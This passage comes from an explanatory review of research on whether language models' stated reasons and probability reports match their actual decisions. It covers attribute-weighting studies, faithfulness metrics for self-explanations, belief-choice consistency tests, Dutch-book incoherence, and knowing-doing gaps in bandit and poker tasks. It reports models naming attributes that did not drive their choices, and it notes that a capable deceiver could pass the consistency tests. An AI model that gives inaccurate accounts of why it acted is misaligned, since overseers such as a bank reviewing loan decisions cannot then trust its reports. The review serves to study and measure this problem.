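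log-odds of choosing A = constant + sum over attributes of weight × (level in A − level in B)

The attribute levels count as −1, 0 and 1. Suppose the fitted weights are 1.2 for efficacy and 0.8 for safety, and the constant is zero. Drug A is two levels safer than drug B but one level less effective, and the other attributes are tied. Safety contributes +1.6 and efficacy −1.2, for a total of 0.4, which corresponds to a 60 per cent chance of choosing A. Safety is the driver of this choice because it contributes most to the predicted option, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

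Across four small models, each with and without extended reasoning, the regression predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices on new problems. A rule that weighted all attributes equally did worse, so the models weighted some attributes more than others. But the attribute they named matched the inferred driver only 61.0 per cent of the time. Because each choice had one named attribute and one inferred driver, this figure is both the share of named attributes that were drivers and the share of drivers that were named.

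The gap between predicting the choice and matching the stated reason varied widely. When GPT-5-nano chose software without extended reasoning, the regression predicted 86.5 per cent of its choices, but the model named the inferred driver only 36.8 per cent of the time. For GPT-5-mini choosing policies with extended reasoning, the figures were 89.0 and 85.2 per cent. Extended reasoning improved the match in every theme for three of the four models. The match fell for Ministral-3-14B, though that comparison used two separately released versions of the model.

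Blind guessing among four attributes would match the driver 25 per cent of the time, but a sensible guesser would name only attributes on which the chosen option is better. There are often just one or two of these, so such a guesser would match the driver roughly half the time if the levels are drawn evenly. This makes the 61 per cent match less impressive. However, a mismatch means little when two attributes contributed almost equally. Freedman and Toni found that the named attribute differed from the driver of the option the model actually chose in 42.0 per cent of cases in the quarter with the closest contributions, but only 11.0 per cent in the quarter with the clearest driver.

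Freedman and Toni tested whether the inferred drivers were real causes by removing one attribute at a time in 314 cases where the inferred driver differed from the attribute the model had named. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, while removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0 per cent. Some of these changes are probably noise, because across the wider study two runs of the same problem gave different choices 27 per cent of the time, including runs that presented the options or attributes in a different order. The named attribute may therefore have had little effect in the 314 cases.

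Freedman and Toni also had each model score the importance of all four attributes in a fresh conversation. The top-scoring attribute matched the driver 61.3 per cent of the time. These scores were more repeatable than the direct answers but matched the drivers no more often, so a model can repeatedly give the same wrong reason.

Freedman and Toni found that the models behave as if they had priorities but can only partly report them. They call this "superficial belief", drawing on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that believing something consists of having stable patterns of behaviour, whatever the system is made of.

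### Necessary causes and sufficient ones

"I approved her because of her income" could mean that her income was necessary, so a different income would have changed the decision, or that it was sufficient, so it was enough for approval regardless of the rest of the form. Suppose the assistant approves anyone with a high income or ten years in the same job, and an applicant has both. Each is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because changing only one leaves the approval in place. If the assistant required both, each would be necessary and neither sufficient.

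Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, measured both properties at the bank BNY:

necessity = share of runs in which the decision changes when only this factor changes

sufficiency = share of runs in which the decision stays the same when this factor remains and the other changeable information is gone

The models answered each edited case three times. In one task, they matched 100 invented clients, each described by 18 details, with one of 13 financial advisers. In the other, they rated the risk of 100 invented prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt contained three or four risky passages, such as profanity or a jailbreak (an attempt to make a model ignore its safety rules). In both tasks, the model named the three factors that had influenced it most, in order. It had to choose them from a fixed list, because models that used their own words named different factors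 from run to run.

The eight models were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, which counts as four models because it was run at four levels of reasoning effort. The table shows their averages. A rank correlation is 1 if the model's order matches the measured order and −1 if the model's order is the exact reverse. A model leaves out a stronger factor if any factor it didn't name scores higher than the weakest one it named.

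| | Choosing advisers | Rating risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Leaves out a more necessary factor | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Leaves out a more sufficient factor | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The models look much better at naming the causes of their risk ratings, partly because they had less to leave out. When a prompt has three risky passages, a model can name them all, whereas in the adviser task 15 details always go unnamed. The measure compares the highest score among those 15 with the lowest among the three named, and each score comes from only three runs, so noise probably accounts for some of the 58 per cent.

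A model that was better at naming the right factors wasn't always better at putting them in order. In the adviser task, Opus 4.6 left out a more necessary factor in 51 per cent of responses, against 64 per cent for Sonnet 5, but Sonnet 5's order was closer to the measured one. As GPT-5.4's reasoning effort rose from none to high, the share of adviser responses that left out a more sufficient factor fell from 76 to 40 per cent, but its ordering didn't improve steadily.

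In the risk task, models cited jailbreak attempts more often than any other kind of passage, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the scores more, by both measures. A reviewer who relied on the models' explanations would pay most attention to jailbreaks and might miss the requests that had more effect on the scores.

When Pawar and colleagues replaced a risky passage with another of the same kind, the rating still changed about 31 to 33 per cent of the time, whether the model had ranked that passage first, second or third. A necessity score of 0.3 in this task could therefore reflect sensitivity to wording alone, which is a reason to set a higher threshold for counting a passage as a real cause.

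### Does the explanation contain enough?

Sufficiency is harder to test for a free-text explanation, because there is no single entry to keep while removing the others. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, compare the original input with other inputs that could have the same explanation. The explanation is sufficient if:

P(output given the original input) = average of P(output given another input) over inputs that could have the same explanation

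The average depends on how common each of those inputs is. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if a model's output can vary while the explanation stays the same, the explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another.

Suppose the assistant tells every high earner, "My decision was based on your income, which is above 40,000", but approves those in the north and refuses those in the south. If all the bank's high earners live in the north, everyone given this explanation is approved, so the explanation is sufficient. If half of them live in the south, people given the same explanation get different decisions, so it is insufficient. The assistant and its explanation are the same in both cases, so calling an explanation sufficient has no definite meaning until someone specifies the inputs.

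Nguyen and colleagues have the model write its own test cases. The model answers a question, explains its answer, then writes alternative inputs that fit the explanation and answers those too. Their score, SCSuff ("self-consistent sufficiency"), compares the new answers with the original one. The explanations were generally insufficient, even though this setting favours the model by letting its own assumptions determine which cases count. Scores were only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy. SCSuff also agreed with tests for particular hidden influences where those tests applied.

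A high score is weaker evidence than a low one. If the assistant associates high incomes with the north, it might invent only northern applicants when asked for cases that fit its explanation. It would approve them all, and the explanation would pass even though it leaves out the role of postcode. The bank's real records had the same problem because they contained few high earners from the poor district.

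### Explanations that name everything

The assistant could name both real causes by listing every entry on the form. If the form had ten entries, only two of its ten stated beliefs would be correct, but a test that measured only the share of real causes named would give it a perfect score.

In the counterfactual test, the tester inserts a word into a question and, if the model's answer changes, checks whether its explanation mentions the word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) describe a flaw in this earlier method in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*. A model that repeats the whole question as its explanation always passes.

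Siegel and colleagues therefore also count mentions of words that made no difference. They treat an explanation as a classifier that tries to pick out the words that changed the answer. Its true-positive rate is the share of those words that it mentions, which is coverage of the real causes. Its false-positive rate is the share of the other words that it mentions anyway. Their phi-CCT score is the Pearson correlation between two yes-or-no variables, whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it:

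phi = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √( (TP + FP) × (TN + FN) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) )

The explanation mentions TP of the words that mattered and omits FN of them. It mentions FP of the words that didn't matter and omits TN of them. Suppose testers insert 100 words, one at a time, and ten of them change the answer.

| Explanation style | Mentions of words that mattered | Mentions of words that didn't | Phi | Area under the curve |
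|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Long | 10 of 10 | 81 of 90 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Repeats everything | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | undefined | 0.50 |

The selective explanations would score lowest on the counterfactual test. They score well above the long ones on phi, but phi also depends on the share of inserted words that matter. If half of the inserted words mattered and the selective explanations kept the same true-positive and false-positive rates, their phi would rise from 0.56 to 0.70.

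The last column avoids this problem. Siegel and colleagues ask models for explanations ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for each length, and measure the area under the resulting curve. (The table uses a single length for simplicity.) An area of 0.5 means that mentions carry no information about which words mattered, and an area of 1 means that they separate those words perfectly from the rest. Longer explanations mention more words of both kinds, which usually moves a model along its curve, so a model gets a higher curve only by distinguishing the words that mattered from the others.

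An expanded version of the study, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, covers 75 models from 13 families and calls the area score F-AUROC. Larger and more capable models were consistently more faithful on every measure. The earlier version also compared chat models with models that only imitated human-written explanations, and found that differences in explanation length could often account for differences in their scores.

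The benefit of size and the weak relationship that Nguyen and colleagues found can both hold, because the two tests measure different things. A larger model might be better at picking out an inserted word that changed its answer, yet still leave much of what the answer depended on out of its explanation. Siegel and colleagues caution that the common-sense questions they used may have one natural solution. If so, a merely plausible explanation would name the right factors too. They suggest testing models on problems that have several plausible solutions, or on problems where a model has an incentive to hide the solution it used.

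Their method also detects mentions by matching words, so it counts a denial as an admission. If the loan assistant wrote that "postcode played no part", the method would count the postcode as named, and the assistant's coverage of the real causes would rise from 50 to 100 per cent.

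## Do a model's probability reports and choices fit one set of beliefs?

Suppose the bank gives the loan assistant an application and asks how likely the applicant is to default. The assistant reports a 60 per cent chance. This is an elicited belief, meaning one that the assistant states because it was asked. In a separate conversation, the bank shows the assistant the same application and asks whether to refuse the loan. Internal alignment requires that one belief about the applicant account for both answers.

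### From a probability to a choice

A probability doesn't settle a decision until we add what is at stake. Suppose the bank offers the assistant a bet that gains two points if the applicant defaults and loses one point if he repays. At a 60 per cent chance of default, the average result is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, so the assistant should accept. A bet that gains r points or loses one is worth taking when:

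p × r > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1 / (r + 1)

A belief of 60 per cent is well above the 33 per cent threshold for r = 2, and would justify accepting much worse odds. In an example from *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024), someone who is 60 per cent sure should accept any bet at least as good as winning four euros if they are right and losing six if they are wrong.

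The bank can set the same threshold without mentioning a bet. It can tell the assistant that approving a defaulter costs twice as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. If p is the chance of default, approving costs 2 × p on average and refusing costs 1 − p, so refusing is cheaper whenever p is above one third. Or the bank can simply tell the assistant to refuse if the chance of default is at least one third. Someone who goes by the average result should give the same answer to all three versions, but a risk-averse person might follow the rule and decline the bet.

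If researchers know the true probability and set the costs themselves, they can work out where a bad decision came from. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, split the avoidable cost of a decision into two parts:

total regret = belief loss + optimisation residual

Belief loss is the extra expected loss from acting on the reported probability instead of the true one. The optimisation residual is the expected loss of the model's actual choice minus that of the choice its report implies. Suppose the applicant's true chance of default is 30 per cent. Approving has an expected loss of 0.6 and refusing has one of 0.7, so the bank should approve. The assistant's report of 60 per cent implies a refusal, which gives a belief loss of 0.1. If the assistant approves anyway, the residual is −0.1 and the total regret is zero.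 Its choice was better than the one its report implied, which suggests that a different belief produced the choice.

Sun and colleagues gave models tables of past cases and asked for a probability and for decisions at nine thresholds, each in its own conversation. On the simplest tables, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no regret when they reasoned before answering. On harder tables, most of Gemini's and Claude's regret came from wrong beliefs. GPT-5.5 without reasoning had large residuals even on the simplest tables. When the researchers told it the probability, it chose the implied action only 87 to 90 per cent of the time.

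### Testing a belief when nobody knows the costs

Usually nobody has told the model how bad each mistake would be. If the assistant reports a 20 per cent risk and refuses the loan, it may just be treating defaults as very expensive. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* introduced two tests that work without knowing how the model weighs these mistakes. The reports and the choices come from separate conversations.

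The sufficiency test checks whether the reported probability contains all the information about the outcome that the choice uses. It starts from how a rational decision-maker values an action:

value of an action = p × (its value if he defaults) + (1 − p) × (its value if he repays)

The two values in brackets are preferences, and they are the same for every applicant. Income, postcode and everything else on the form can affect the decision only by changing p. So if two applicants have the same p, the assistant should be equally likely to refuse either of them, whatever its preferences are. Among applicants with the same p, knowing whom the assistant refused should not help predict who defaults.

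Suppose the bank runs the assistant on old loans with known outcomes, and the assistant reports a 60 per cent chance of default for 100 of them. It refuses 50 and approves 50. If 40 of the refused borrowers defaulted but only 20 of the approved ones did, the choices contain information that is missing from the reports. No set of costs could explain this difference if the assistant really believed that each of the 100 loans had a 60 per cent chance of default.

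The argument assumes that preferences concern only the action and the outcome. An assistant biased against the poor district might refuse its residents whatever their risk of default. If people there also default more often, the assistant's refusals would predict default, and its prejudice would look like hidden knowledge in the test. The paper accepts this limitation because a preference that could vary with every detail on the form would explain any behaviour.

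The monotonicity test checks whether choices shift in one direction as the reported probability rises. In the formula above, the values of refusing and approving each change by their own fixed amount with every extra point of p, so the gap between them moves steadily in one direction. An assistant would fail if it refused 10 per cent of applicants at a reported risk of 20 per cent, 70 per cent at a risk of 40 per cent and 30 per cent at a risk of 60 per cent, because no fixed preferences make refusal more attractive and then less attractive as the risk rises.

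If the assistant can also refer a case to a human, it might do so most often at middling risks, so the referral rate could rise and then fall as reported risk increases. The test therefore uses a score for each action, which represents how much more valuable the action is if the applicant defaults than if he repays. The choices pass if some set of scores makes the average score rise from each band of reported risk to the next.

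Both tests allow some randomness in the model's decisions, as long as better actions are more likely. The paper proves that if a model satisfies both conditions, its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a nearly rational decision-maker who holds the reported belief. This doesn't show that the model holds the belief, since a capable enough deceiver could satisfy both conditions too. The sufficiency test alone is especially easy to pass. An agent that reports random numbers and acts at random passes it, so a belief with no basis in the evidence can pass too.

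### How large the gap is

The researchers applied the tests to four medical tasks. They took heart patients from hospital records and diabetes cases from a US telephone health survey. For the other two tasks, on crying infants and on children with fever, they used probability models built by an expert in paediatrics. Each language model saw 200 cases per task, each case five times, and could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

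All 16 combinations of model and task failed the strict sufficiency test. To measure how large each failure was, the researchers trained a separate program to predict who was ill, first using only the model's reported probability and then using its choice as well. The table shows the percentage by which adding the choice reduced the program's error.

| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
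|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4 | 9.9 | 22.4 | 14.6 |
| Crying | 6.3 | 6.9 | −3.5 | 11.1 |
| Fever | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 30.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 15.2 |

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* calls the gap small for the strongest models. That description is fair on average, but not for heart disease, where DeepSeek's choices contained a good deal of information that was missing from its reports. The zeros for diabetes also need careful interpretation, because a model that gave almost everyone the same diagnosis would score near zero regardless of its beliefs.

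Some of the gap may come from noise in the reports. When the researchers repeated a question word for word, the reported probabilities typically varied by about 10 percentage points. If a model's belief is 50 per cent but one report is 60, its choice will contain information that the report lacks, even though the same belief produced both. Llama's reports were also sensitive to wording, moving by about 22 points when the prompt said the estimate would be scored by its squared error. The other models' reports moved about as much as they did between repeats.

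The models did better on monotonicity. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices clearly shifted in one direction as the reported risk rose, and in six more the data were compatible with a weaker version of the condition. Only Llama on the fever cases clearly violated it. So the reports usually ranked patients in an order that fit the choices, even where the choices depended on information missing from the reports.

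### Probabilities that don't add up

A set of beliefs can also break the rules of probability. Suppose the assistant reports a 30 per cent chance of default for an applicant whose form omits his length of employment. It then gives a 70 per cent chance that he has been in his job for over five years, a 10 per cent risk of default if he has, and a 50 per cent risk if he hasn't. The last three answers imply an overall risk of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22 per cent, which contradicts the 30 per cent it first reported.

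The medical study ran this check with patient attributes, and the models' errors were typically much larger than those of a program trained on the true probabilities. Models that had done well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here. The results can differ because an assistant can always act on its figure of 30 per cent even though that figure doesn't follow from its other beliefs, or it can have perfectly consistent probabilities and ignore them when it decides.

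*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured this kind of incoherence in money. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, which is possible only if the probabilities behind the odds contradict each other. The researchers asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. One model gave 40.00 per cent to a small fall, 38.33 per cent to a small rise, and 81.67 per cent to a return in either range. The first two add up to only 78.33 per cent. Someone who bet on each of them at the model's odds, and against the combined range, would keep the difference of 3.34 points. Spread over three equal bets, that is a guaranteed profit of about 1.1 per cent of the total stake.

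The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 per cent of the stake for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 per cent for the least coherent. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, was more coherent than newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. More coherent models tended to forecast better, but coherence doesn't require accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent.

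GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost vanished when it answered all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt. It rose when the prompt included irrelevant remarks, such as a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly found that models' beliefs often break the rules of probability across separate conversations, while stronger models mostly follow them within a single conversation. A model that can see all the questions or its earlier answers can make its probabilities consistent as it writes, without having had coherent beliefs beforehand.

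### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treat any single answer as a noisy reading of a belief. They estimate the belief from many answers and test whether it predicts the rest. In each of three domains, they gave a model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases. One prompt asked for a probability and two asked for a rating on a five-step scale. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these was in plain words, and the other 12 framed the decision as a bet, a pair of error costs or an explicit rule, each at thresholds of 33, 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

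In the first domain, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease and should be screened. In the second, it read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a secret enemy, and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf. In the third, it read descriptions of social science experiments and predicted whether answers would be higher on average in one condition than in the other. These last predictions are causal beliefs, because in a randomised experiment the difference between conditions is the effect of the treatment.

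The statistical model gives each case a single hidden number, z, which stands for the degree of belief that the patient is ill, the player is the werewolf or the first condition scores higher. Reported probabilities scatter around z. For each decision prompt, the chance of a "yes" rises with z according to a logistic curve, which we can write as:

odds of "yes" = (odds of z / odds of the threshold)^b

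A probability p has odds of p / (1 − p). A belief of 60 per cent therefore has odds of 1.5, which is three times the odds of 0.5 for a threshold of one third. The parameter b measures how sharply the choice changes around the threshold. If b is 2, the odds of accepting the bet are 3² = 9 to 1, or a 90 per cent chance. If b is 5, they are 3⁵ = 243 to 1, so the model would almost always accept.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on one set of cases and tested them on others. On each test case, they estimated z from the three probability judgements and predicted the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and predicted the judgements. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order (guessing would give 0.5), and by R², the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for.

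For the most capable of the nine models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² between 60 and 90 per cent. Both were much lower for less capable models, whose choices rose only weakly and noisily with z. The strongest models came closer to switching from "no" to "yes" at a fixed point. Allowing a second hidden number for each case, or more flexible curves, did not detectably improve the fit.

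The predictions also carried over to new situations. The researchers fitted the curves on two of the three ways of stating a threshold, such as bets and rules, and predicted choices for the third. They did the same across the three domains, then changed both the domain and the way of stating the threshold at once. For the best models, the predicted ranking of choices stayed nearly perfect and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Predictions for less capable models lost much more accuracy, so an observer would need separate behavioral data for each setting.

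For the best models, the answer to the plain probability question gave over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined, so learning what a strong model believes doesn't require 16 questions. The strongest models' decisions also contained little information about the true outcome beyond the inferred z, which supports the idea that noise in single reports explains part of the gap in the medical study.

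Many weaker models needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule. Such a model might report a 60 per cent chance of an event and turn down a two-to-one bet on it. One underlying belief can still explain its choices if it reliably accepts better bets and bets on likelier events. The fault then lies in how it converts that belief into an answer. Instructions about costs can fail for a different reason. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that models tend to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the ones a user specifies.

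These results cover only yes-or-no questions with thresholds of one third or lower. All the prompts also told the model to reason before answering, so a strong model could have written down a probability each time and applied the stated threshold to it. The study measures whether the answers are consistent with each other, but the probability they share could still be a poor estimate. For example, a model that judged kidney disease by age alone could score very well, because all 16 answers would depend on age.

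### Beliefs that change during reasoning

A model's reasoning text varies from run to run, and its belief varies too. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five times without asking for a number, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the reasoning texts accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities reported for a given case. The assistant might therefore report a 40 per cent risk after one chain of thought and 65 per cent after another, from the same form.

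The researchers also tested how well they could predict a model's answers from its other answers about the same case. Predictions were usually better, sometimes by a wide margin, when both sets of answers came after the same reasoning, but they were still useful when the reasoning differed. So some of the belief comes from the trained model and some from the particular conversation.

This complicates every test that asks for the belief in one conversation and the choice in another. Suppose the assistant reports 40 per cent in the first and refuses a loan in the second, under a rule that sets the threshold at 50 per cent. It may have reasoned its way to 65 per cent before refusing, in which case each answer would fit the belief it had reached in that conversation. The bank still couldn't rely on the report, because it can't tell from one conversation what the assistant will conclude in the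 next.

### When stated beliefs didn't predict behaviour

Two studies from 2025 found a much poorer fit between models' probability reports and their choices. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about open questions from a forecasting site and then had them bet at the market's odds. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models' rate of betting on the other side was often above 50 per cent. Seeing the market's estimate could have changed a model's belief, but a model that moved only partway towards that estimate should still bet on the same side, in a smaller amount.

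In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested beliefs about people. Researchers who simulate people with language models would save money if a model could predict how its characters will behave. The study used the trust game, in which the first player receives ten dollars and chooses how much to send to a second player. The amount triples on the way, and the second player decides how much to return, so sending more shows more trust.

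Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B took the first player's role as 50 invented people with different ages, degrees, political views and personalities. The models also stated their causal beliefs, either by ranking the levels of each trait by their effect on trust or by estimating how many dollars people at each level would send. The table shows the rank correlations between these beliefs and the amounts the invented people sent.

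| What the model predicted | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, without the rules of the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Trust, with the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dollars sent, with the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

These figures are medians across nine traits, and the results differed a lot between traits. All three models correctly predicted how openness to experience would affect their characters' behaviour, but for education the correlation was negative for every model and every way of asking. Explaining the game beforehand didn't help overall. When the models estimated dollar amounts, they greatly exaggerated how much personality would matter.

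The correlations are rough measures, however. For a trait with only two levels, such as being a US citizen or not, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, so guessing at random would give a perfect score half the time. And if a trait hardly affects how much the characters send, chance determines how its levels rank, and no stated belief could predict the ranking.

Mannekote and colleagues also put each model's own beliefs into its role-playing prompt. The correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma. When they gave the models altered beliefs instead, the models' behaviour matched those beliefs poorly. In another test, the models predicted what they would send as a particular character over several rounds, and their predictions were mostly worse for rounds further ahead.

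Differences in model capability probably explain part of the contrast with Smolin and Wilder. The trust-game models date from 2024, and the less capable models in the newer study also had weak links between belief and choice. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length might do better.

The beliefs also differ in kind. "This patient probably has kidney disease" concerns a single case and bears directly on whether to screen that patient. "Older people are more trusting" is a claim about an average, so it doesn't determine how much a particular 70-year-old with low openness and a conservative outlook should send. For the claim to hold across 50 characters, a model has to give age the right weight in each conversation without seeing the other 49. The loan assistant's claim that income matters more than length of employment is also general, so high internal alignment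 on single cases wouldn't guarantee that its general causal claims match its decisions.

The studies also asked for probabilities in different ways. Smolin and Wilder averaged out noise by combining several answers about the same case, each given after some reasoning. Pal and colleagues took some of their probabilities from a one-letter answer with no reasoning, and compared a single estimate with a single bet. Repeating the trust game with one of the strongest current models would show how much of the difference in results comes from the models and how much from the type of belief.

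### Is "belief" the right word?

Smolin and Wilder draw on interpretationism, the view that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and holds that belief. In a blog post, Wilder traces a version of this view to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He adds that the prediction must rely on a belief that connects to choices as a rational agent's would, since many predictable systems have no beliefs. Without a standard like this, we could explain any behaviour by inventing strange enough beliefs and preferences.

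On this view, the strongest models have beliefs, at least for simple decisions about a single unknown fact. One probability, combined with the thresholds that decision theory recommends, predicts choices they haven't made yet, including choices in unfamiliar settings. Much work on AI safety depends on such a notion of belief. For example, a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise, so a test for lying needs a way to establish what the model believes.

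Some critics object that models are too inconsistent to have beliefs. Their answers change with the framing of a question, their bets contradict their reports and their probabilities don't add up. Smolin and Wilder reply that people are inconsistent in the same ways, and we still say that people have beliefs. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' errors resemble human ones. But the reply works only for inconsistency that leaves behaviour predictable, so it doesn't justify attributing beliefs to the weaker models, whose inferred beliefs predict much less of their behaviour.

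Others regard talk of a model's beliefs as anthropomorphism or even a category mistake, and better predictions won't persuade them. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. They also leave open whether a belief requires a particular kind of internal state.

Outward behaviour can't settle whether a model holds one set of beliefs. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a guessing game in which a model secretly picks an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The model could switch to a different object halfway through without contradicting itself. For instance, if the player has only asked whether the object is alive, the model could switch from one animal to another. The player couldn't tell from the answers that the belief behind them had changed.

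## Why do models state the right belief and then act against it?

If the loan assistant reports a 60 per cent risk of default and then approves the loan, the bank can't tell whether the estimate or the approval was the mistake, because nobody knows the applicant's true risk. In games and simulations, researchers know the rules, so they can calculate what a player should believe and do, then check each step between the evidence and the action. They call it a knowing-doing gap when a model works out or states the right answer and then does something else.

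### The button nobody pressed

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports an early measurement using a bandit problem. The player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible from several buttons, each of which pays a random amount around its own average. The player has to divide the presses between the best button so far and buttons that might turn out to be better.

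A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) tries every button once, then presses whichever has the highest score. A button's score is its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the player presses that button. In one of the paper's example prompts, the player has received 0.3 and 0.24 from green, 0.1 from blue, −0.5 from orange and 0.5 from red, and has never tried yellow. UCB would press yellow because it is untried, while a greedy player would press red because it has the highest average so far.

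Gemma 2 27B, an open model that Google released in 2024, had to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. Over 64 games, its calculations picked out the right button 87 per cent of the time. Even then, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of cases it made the greedy choice, the best button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64 per cent.)

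Gemma 2 27B did poorly mostly because it explored too little. In games with ten buttons, it tried only about 65 per cent of them. When every button had been tried for it at the start, it earned almost as much as the UCB algorithm, so it could choose well among buttons it had evidence about.

Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller versions, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever reasoning leads to higher payments. After training, both earned closer to what they would have earned by always pressing the best button, and the smaller one tried 12 per cent more of the buttons. Adding a reward for trying something new raised the share of buttons tried from 50 to 70 per cent. They conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap. But their breakdown of right calculations and wrong presses covers the 27-billion-parameter model, which didn't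 receive this training, so the evidence for that conclusion is indirect.

The experiment also doesn't show which step failed. The researchers checked the scores that Gemma calculated, but not whether it then named the button it would press. It might have scored yellow correctly and then written that red was the safer choice. In that case the mistake would be in its reasoning, and the press would have followed from that reasoning.

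### Two steps in a poker hand

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested two steps separately in Texas Hold'em poker. In the first, the model goes from its reasoning to a stated conclusion, such as "raise". In the second, it goes from that conclusion to the action it sends to the poker program.

For the second step, the models wrote their conclusion on a marked line before giving the action. The table shows how often the action differed from that conclusion. It also shows the result of a cruder method, in which a program guesses the conclusion from phrases in the reasoning such as "should raise".

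| Model | Mismatch, marked line | Mismatch, guessed from phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.8% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.4% | not measurable |

Models often mention several moves while reasoning, and the phrase-matching program recorded the last one it found. If a model wrote that it should raise, although some players would find it best to call, the program would record "call". Most of the apparent gap therefore came from the program misreading the models' answers. The figure for DeepSeek covers only the 62 per cent of its answers that included the marked line.

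Wang examined the first step by having Haiku and DeepSeek write out their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, a rule and a decision. Pot odds are the amount a player must pay to stay in the hand, as a share of the pot after that payment. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than five percentage points above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42 per cent chance of winning against pot odds of 16.7 per cent and restated the rule, under which it should have raised. It called instead because it judged its hand to be of "marginal strength".

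Wang compared the models' decisions with the decisions the rule would give using the true chances, estimated from 500 simulated deals. Haiku made the wrong decision in more than a third of cases. The next table sorts the errors that could be traced, 653 by Haiku and 466 by DeepSeek.

| Source of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Bad estimate of the chance of winning | 37.8% | 51.5% |
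| Good estimate, rule misapplied | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Too close to call | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Haiku misapplied the rule 218 times, and was too cautious in 217 of them. A model that couldn't compare two numbers would make mistakes in both directions. Wang attributes the pattern to hedging. In an experiment that supports this, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without second thoughts about the hand, cut misapplications from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of its decisions.

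But Haiku had copied the rule from the prompt, and the rule is crude. It recommends raising with any hand that is even slightly better than the pot odds, however many opponents remain. Haiku may have relied on its own judgement of poker instead. In that case, its written rule would still be a misleading account of its decision, but it wouldn't have acted against anything it believed.

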